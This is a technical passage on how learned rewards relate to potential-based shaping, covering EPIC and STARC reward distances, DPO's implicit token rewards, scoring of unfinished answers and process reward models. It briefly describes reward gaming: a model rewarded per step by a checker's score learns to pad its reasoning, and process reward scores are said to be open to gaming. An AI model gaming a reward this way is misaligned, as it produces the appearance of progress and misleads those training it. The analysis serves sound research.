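When outcomes depend on chance, the learned reward also depends on how the judge scores them. A judge who uses regret gives an action the same score however it turns out, so even a model that receives the next state learns one score per action, averaged over the original transition probabilities. A judge who uses change in expected return also counts luck, and scores each transition at r + γV∗(s') − V∗(s). The model can then learn potential-based shaping that remains valid when those probabilities change.

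Mistaken beliefs cause the same problem. The judge who believed that the corridor wraps around would assign a score of 0 to moving left from cell 0, so an agent trained on these advantages would again keep bumping into the wall. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* says that such a reward suits the world the judge imagined but may be misleading in the real one.

### Rewards that arrive early

Christiano and colleagues noticed in 2017 that learned rewards can reflect rewards that come later. On their simulated robots, agents trained on 1,400 labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward may have been better shaped, because it was positive for any behaviour that typically precedes high reward.

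*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* cites this result as a sign that people consider future rewards when they choose. But the 1,400 labels came from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The program did not look ahead, so the anticipation in the learned reward must have come from how the learner fitted the data.

One possible mechanism is that the learner only has information about each segment's total reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 for landing after a jump, and a landing always follows one step after take-off. A reward of ½ for each of the two steps gives the same total in every segment that contains both. This change is potential-based shaping, with a potential of ½ while the robot is in the air. Only segments that include one step without the other can reveal the difference. They make up 2 in n + 1 of the possible segments of length n that contain at least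 one of the two steps, which is two thirds at length 2 and 8% at length 25. With long segments, the learner therefore has little evidence against spreading a reward over the steps before it, and regularisation that favours small values would make such spreading more likely.

In some tasks, human judges added useful hints. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, human labels worked significantly better than the program's labels. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which asked people to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright. The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful. The evidence is limited because each robot task had only one run with human labels. The preference for standing upright also need not act as potential-based shaping, because a learned reward that gives a bonus for every upright step could in principle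 change which policy is best.

Other differences from the true reward are errors. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

### Telling shaping from error

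Comparing a learned reward with the true one step by step does not separate shaping from error. This was the weakness of Adikari and colleagues' rank correlation.

A better test first puts both rewards into a canonical form, a standard version that is the same for all shaping-equivalent rewards. The best-known method is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its canonical form is

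C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

The capital letters S, A and S' stand for states and an action drawn independently at random from fixed distributions, and m is the average potential of a randomly drawn state. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first term, γ²m − γΦ(s') to the second, Φ(s) − γm to the third and γm − γ²m to the fourth. These additions sum to 0, so the shaping cancels out.

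EPIC then measures how closely the two canonical rewards move together. As *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) sets out, it uses the Pearson distance

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 when one reward is the reverse of the other.

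The table shows the results of applying EPIC to several learned rewards for the corridor, with γ = 1. The calculation gives equal weight to all five cells, to both actions, and to ten transitions (the eight moves before the goal and two steps of waiting there).

| Learned reward | Distance from the plain reward | Best behaviour under it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward plus V∗ as a potential | 0 | walk to the goal |
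| Offset of 0.5 on every move | 0 | walk to the goal |
| Offset of 1.5 on every move | 1 | wander forever |
| Human weights, one-step segments | 0.17 | walk to the goal |
| One stored advantage per cell and action | 0.42 | walk to the goal |

EPIC detects the harmful offset only because the comparison includes steps after the episode ends. If it covered only moves before the goal, any constant offset would vanish from the canonical form. A constant offset can change the optimal policy when episodes can end at different times, although *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) counts such offsets among the changes that preserve it.

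The stored advantages are far from the plain reward, at a distance of 0.42, although they lead to the same behaviour. The formula pairs states at random, so it also uses transitions that cannot happen in the corridor, such as a jump from cell 0 to cell 3. On those transitions, a stored advantage differs from a properly shaped reward. The large distance therefore indicates possible problems in changed environments more than in this one.

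The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two later methods that address the limits of EPIC. DARD, by Wulfe and colleagues (2022), accounts for the environment's dynamics when it removes shaping, which makes the distance a better predictor of behaviour. STARC, by Skalse and colleagues (2023), is a general method for constructing such distances. EPIC gives only an upper limit on how much worse a policy trained on the learned reward can be, while STARC distances also give a lower limit, so a large distance means that the policy can be much worse. Any other distance that gives both limits must agree with STARC distances up to constant factors.

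*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) illustrates the problem with having only an upper limit. It studied methods that improve a reward function over several rounds, and used EPIC to compare each round's best reward with the benchmark's own reward on 1,024 transitions from a competent policy. The rewards did not move closer to the benchmark's over the rounds, and closeness did not predict success. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on one set of robot tasks and +0.08 on another, and on individual tasks it ranged from −0.4 to +0.4.

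Those rewards came from repeated redesign, not from comparisons of segments. Rewards learned from people usually have no true reward to be measured against, but the same tools can compare two learned rewards. A researcher could fit one reward to single steps and another to 25-step segments from the same judges, then measure the distance between them before and after putting them into canonical form. If most of the distance disappears, segment length has mainly changed the shaping. If it remains, at least one reward contains an error that could change the agent's behaviour.

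## Complete answers, prefixes and steps in language models

People who compare two answers from a chatbot usually read both to the end. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each answer is a trajectory. Both answers in a pair start from the same prompt and are complete, so comparing them reveals nothing about shaping. Yet many methods need rewards for single tokens, partial answers or steps of reasoning.

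### Counting rewards on a tree

The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token to the end. Two different texts never lead to the same state, so the states form a tree rooted at the prompt. There is usually no discounting (γ = 1), and a finished answer is a terminal state with a potential of 0.

If there are only two tokens, A and B, and every answer has three tokens, the tree has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 transitions, each with its own reward, and 8 complete answers. Unlimited Boltzmann comparisons of complete answers determine 7 independent differences between their returns. The six unfinished prefixes A, B, AA, AB, BA and BB can each have any potential, and the prompt's potential shifts all eight returns by the same amount. The 7 differences, 6 prefix potentials and 1 constant account for all 14 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

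For example, suppose only the answer AAA is rewarded, with 1 on its last token. An engineer could instead give a reward of 1 for an opening A and subtract it at the first B that follows. Every complete answer has the same return under both schemes, so comparing complete answers cannot distinguish them. The second scheme is the first shaped with a potential of 1 at A and AA.

Suppose people also compare unfinished answers of equal length and score them by partial return. The prefixes A and B both have a return of 0 under the first scheme, but 1 and 0 under the second, so with β = 1 the predicted share for A rises from 50% to 73%. These comparisons determine one independent difference in return between prefixes of length 1, three at length 2 and seven at length 3, but leave one constant per depth undetermined. For example, raising the potentials of A and B by the same amount adds that amount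 to both first-token rewards and subtracts it from all four second-token rewards.

| Comparisons | Independent numbers revealed | Left undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answers | 7 | 6 potentials and 1 constant |
| Also prefixes of equal length | 11 | 1 constant per depth |
| Also prefixes of different lengths | 13 | 1 constant |
| Also one prefix against the empty prefix | 14 | nothing |

Real answers differ in length, so one may end after 20 tokens while another continues. Comparing the two at that length determines the constant for that depth, because the finished answer has a potential of 0.

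The last three rows of the table assume that people judge a prefix only by what it already contains. If they instead judge it by how the answer is likely to turn out, they are using the bootstrapped return. The shaping terms then cancel because both prefixes share a prompt, and the count stays at 7 no matter how many prefixes people compare.

Those 7 numbers are still enough to choose the best token at each of the tree's 7 forks.

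### The reward inside a language model

The usual way to train a language model on comparisons is to fit a reward model first. Reinforcement learning then raises the reward, with a penalty for straying from a reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) skips the reward model. It treats a whole answer as one action and uses the fact that a number depending only on the prompt cancels between two answers. The method, DPO for short, then reads an answer's reward from the probabilities that the trained model π and the reference model π_ref give it:

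reward = λ log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The papers call it β, but this report uses β for the sharpness of choices. Training adjusts π until these rewards fit the comparisons.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply the same idea to single tokens. With the penalty, the value of adding token a to text s is

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ log π_ref(a|s) + V∗(s')

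and the best policy satisfies λ log π(a|s) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s). Substituting the first equation into the second gives

λ log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V∗(s') − V∗(s)

The reward that DPO assigns to a token is therefore the true reward shaped with V∗. Here V∗ includes the penalty and equals λ times the logarithm of the average of exp(future reward/λ) over the reference model's continuations.

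In the small tree, suppose the reference model picks A and B equally often, AAA earns 1 at its last token and λ = 1. V∗ is then 0.19 at the prompt, 0.36 after A and 0.62 after AA. DPO gives rewards of 0.16, 0.26 and 0.38 to the three tokens of AAA, which add up to 0.81. The rewards for every other answer add up to −0.19, so AAA is still ahead by 1. The probability of AAA rises from 12.5% to 28%.

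This division among the tokens comes from the requirement that the next-token probabilities after any text add up to 1, not from the comparisons. The requirement removes one free number per prefix. It is a normalisation, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists as one way to set a potential that behaviour leaves undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues find the missing potential in the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Adding the same amount to all logits after a given text leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the Q-function and the reward read from the logits.

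Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token reward up to shaping if the compared answers share a prompt and are complete. If the answers stop midway, the implied rewards add up to the partial return plus V∗(last) − V∗(prompt). DPO would then suit judges who consider how an unfinished answer is likely to turn out, but not judges who score by partial return.

To check whether the token rewards make sense, they took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level. The implied rewards singled out the erroneous tokens and changed little elsewhere. This is one illustrative case, and they call for larger studies.

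Nikulkov (2026) ran a broader test in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, training reward models on top of seven language models and measuring how often they picked the preferred answer after reading only the first half of each answer. Ordinary reward models picked it 48–60% of the time and DPO-style rewards 74–80%, as one would expect if the first-half total includes V∗ of the half-written text. On complete answers the order reversed, with 84–94% for ordinary reward models and 78–84% for DPO-style ones.

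Other methods divide an answer's reward explicitly. *RED* (2024) gives each token a reward equal to the change in a reward model's score when that token is added. These rewards add up to the final score minus the empty answer's score. Since the empty answer's score depends only on the prompt, this is also potential-based shaping. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) splits the reward among sentences and then tokens, with shares that add up to the total. But a sentence's share depends on the rest of the answer, so the same opening can receive different amounts in two answers, which is impossible with a potential defined on prefixes.

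*TokenRatio* (2026) observes that existing "token-level" methods still fit a preference model for whole answers and differ mainly in how they spread the signal over tokens. It instead assumes a preference model for single tokens and fits it to comparisons of whole answers. These comparisons cannot reveal a potential either, so any further information about single tokens must come from the assumed model.

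### An unfinished answer can get any score

Some methods leave the language model unchanged and steer it with a reward model as it generates text. At each step, they score every candidate token by adding its log-probability to a multiple of the reward model's score for the text so far with that token added. The reward model was usually trained only on complete answers.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that such a reward model may give an unfinished answer any score. A prefix's score is the sum of its token rewards, and training constrains only the sums over complete answers, so there are more unknowns than equations. This is the same freedom as choosing the six potentials in the small tree. They describe an extreme case in which the reward model gives 0 to every unfinished answer, so steering by it has no effect until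 the last token.

Shaping doesn't harm an agent that plans ahead, but this kind of steering uses only the next token's score. The three reward models below all give AAA a score of 1 and every other complete answer in the small tree a score of 0. The table shows the chance that steering produces AAA if the language model picks A and B equally often and the reward score has a weight of 1.

| Potential of unfinished prefixes | Chance of writing AAA |
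|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 18% |
| V∗ with λ = 1 | 28% |
| −3 after the first A, 0 elsewhere | 2% |

With V∗ as the potential, steering gives exactly the same probabilities as DPO or penalised reinforcement learning. With the last potential, steering does worse than no steering, which produces AAA 12.5% of the time.

Rashid and colleagues also tested a real reward model. They cut pairs of human-written summaries at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, left some pairs whole, and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising to complete. The reward model's preferences matched theirs on 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut pairs, respectively, and on 80% of the whole ones. The test used 40 pairs, only about ten per length.

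A result in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. For each of 50 prompts, a language model wrote up to 128 tokens, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the text after each block of 32. The correlation between the partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third.

Both results can hold. The theorem is about which scores the training data allow, but a neural network does not score each prefix independently. It processes a cut-off answer with the same weights as a short complete one, so similar texts tend to get similar scores. After three blocks, its input also includes at least three quarters of the answer. The network's design and training therefore determine which of the many potentials that fit the data it learns. This potential may be useful, but the comparisons do not guarantee that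 the next reward model will have a similar one.

Quamar and colleagues compare a model's partial scores with its own final scores, while *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares partial scores with people's choices. Quamar and colleagues report a Kendall correlation, which is based on how often two scores put a pair in the same order. It rises from 0.42 after the first block to 0.84 after the third, meaning that 71% and then 92% of pairs are in the same order. If the final score matches people's choice in 80% of pairs, and the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated, the score after one block matches people's choice in 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2 = 63% of pairs. The results in *From Outcomes to Processes*, on the same collection of dialogues, are close to this. Existing reward models favoured the beginning of the preferred answer in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and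 60% after 50.

Even a modest signal can be useful when a program draws many candidates. Quamar and colleagues generated an average of 30 candidates per block, with more for early blocks than late ones, and kept the highest-scoring candidate for each block. On the dialogue prompts, this beat picking the best of 30 complete answers for all eight language models they tried, with the same amount of compute.

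### Choosing a potential for prefixes

Several methods train the reward model to score prefixes, and each amounts to a choice of potential. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows how much the choice matters. The language model is equally likely to finish one prefix with an answer whose reward is 6 or −6, and it always finishes another with an answer whose reward is 4. All reward comes at the end, so both partial returns are 0 and each prefix's score is its potential.

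| How the method scores a prefix | Lead of the risky prefix over the safe one |
|---|---|
| Best completion | 2 |
| DPO's V∗, λ = 1 | 1.3 |
| Strict score consistency | 0 |
| Labels inherited from complete answers | −0.2 |
| DPO's V∗, λ = 10 | −2.3 |
| Average completion | −4 |

Rashid and colleagues (2024) let prefixes inherit labels from complete answers. If one answer beats another, they count each prefix of the winner as better than the equally long prefix of the loser. They prove that with unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that an answer continuing the first prefix beats an answer continuing the second. The potential therefore depends on how the answers in the dataset continue. In the table, the risky prefix has a small negative lead because its completions win 44% of comparisons under Boltzmann choice with β = 1.

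The proof assumes that some set of scores can reproduce all these odds, but sometimes none can. One example adds a third prefix that always leads to an answer worth 0, and a fourth that always leads to one worth 5. The third ties with a prefix that leads to 10 or −10 equally often, and the fourth very nearly ties with it too. But the fourth beats the third 99% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, so the learner can only fit them approximately.

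In 2025, Rashid and colleagues criticised inherited labels. Suppose the best answer beats a second answer, and the second beats two poor ones that begin like the best. The best answer's opening then wins only one comparison out of three, and it scores lower than the second answer's opening because the dataset contains more bad continuations of it. Still, in the 2024 experiments on summarising posts, inherited labels worked better than training the reward model only on complete answers. Steering with them reached an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 without them and 2.41 with full reinforcement learning.

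If a prefix's score is the average final score of its possible completions, the potential is a value function for the language model that writes them. Nikulkov trains for this by adding two terms to the usual loss, one that pulls each prefix's score toward the final score and one that pulls neighbouring scores together. With his largest model, accuracy after reading half of an answer rose from 60% to 89%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 94%. He notes that the scores only approximate the true averages and that these averages shift when the language model changes, though in his experiments an unchanged reward model still worked during training.

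In 2025, Rashid and colleagues score a prefix by its best completion instead. Their training makes each prefix's score equal the highest score among its one-token extensions:

V(prefix) = max V(prefix + token)

This is the optimal value function without a penalty. The method assumes no discounting and no reward before the end. Rashid and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, a prefix of the best answer never scores below any other prefix. In their summarising task, the method reached an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for inherited labels and 1.15 for average completions. But the highest-scoring of many continuations may be one that the reward model overrates, especially if no comparison in the data resembles it.

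They argue that a prefix's score should not depend on the language model being improved. Whether this is right depends on what finishes the answer. If the unchanged language model writes the rest, the risky prefix is worth 0 on average and the safe one is the better choice. If the later steps can reliably reach the good ending, the risky prefix is worth 6. DPO's potential lies between these values and favours the risky prefix when λ is below about 3.

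Xie and colleagues propose score consistency, which requires that if one answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other answer's prefix of the same length. This severely restricts the potential. In the example, 6 is higher than 4, so the risky prefix must score at least as high as the safe one. But 4 is higher than −6, so the reverse must also hold and the two must tie. Xie and colleagues prove that a consistent reward model can guide the search to the best answer, but after a tie this works only if the search happens to pick the right branch.

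They also found that giving prefixes the same label as the complete answers often conflicts with judgements of the prefixes themselves. When two large language models stood in for human judges, their judgements matched the labels for fewer than 45% of pairs after 5 tokens and fewer than 65% after 50. The researchers therefore train on inherited labels but discard prefix pairs where a second reward model's scores contradict the label, and give more weight to pairs where that model is confident. This assumes that the second model's prefix scores are meaningful, although it was trained on complete answers.

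### Comparing and scoring steps

In mathematics and programming, a natural unit is a reasoning step, and judges can compare two possible next steps from the same partial solution. Both segments begin in the same state but usually end in different unfinished states, so judges who score by partial return still reveal differences in potential between those end states.

If each token in the small tree is a step, adding such comparisons at every fork to comparisons of complete answers raises the count from 7 to 10. The forks after the prompt, A and B each add one. The forks at the last token add none, because comparisons of complete answers that differ only in their last token already determine those differences. Four constants stay free, since the potentials of two neighbouring branches can still shift by the same amount without affecting any comparison. Comparing prefixes of equal length gives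 a slightly higher count, 11, because it also compares branches that grow from different prefixes.

If people instead prefer the step that is more likely to lead to a good answer, the count stays at 7. Their choices then reflect the values of the two continuations, which complete answers already determine. Step comparisons can still greatly reduce the data needed, much as comparing sentences sped up learning for Assmus and colleagues.

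Process reward models score each step without a comparison. *VeriGate* (2026) describes such a model as scoring the next step given the problem and the reasoning so far, and warns that these scores can be biased or open to gaming. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step's score as the probability that the solution up to that step leads to a correct final answer. This probability is the value of the prefix for the model that writes the continuations, so it can be used directly as a potential.

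*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents process rewards as potential-based shaping, with a checker's partial credit as the potential, and concludes that they preserve the optimal policy. This holds only if the reward for each step is the change in the checker's score. Suppose the score is the model's chance of solving the problem, which starts at 0.5 and is 0.8 after every step but the last. If the reward for each of those steps is the score itself, ten steps add up to 8 and three add up to 2.4, so the model learns to pad its reasoning. If the reward is the change in score, it is 0.3 for the first step, zero for the following ones, and 0.2 for the final step if the answer is correct. The total for a correct solution is then 0.5 in both cases.

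Estimating these values directly also avoids having to infer them from comparisons. Li and colleagues use data in which a model finished each partial solution 16 times and a program counted the correct answers. If the true probability is one half, such an estimate has a standard error of 0.125, so counts of 8 and 10 out of 16 hardly distinguish two steps. Their model therefore predicts each score and how reliable it is. Using both to choose among 16 candidate solutions raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over a standard process reward model.

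Training on final answers alone seems to leave out much of this information. Nikulkov trained prefix scores without step labels, and they averaged 44.9 out of 100 on a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. A model trained on step labels reached 78.3, but it was nine times as large.
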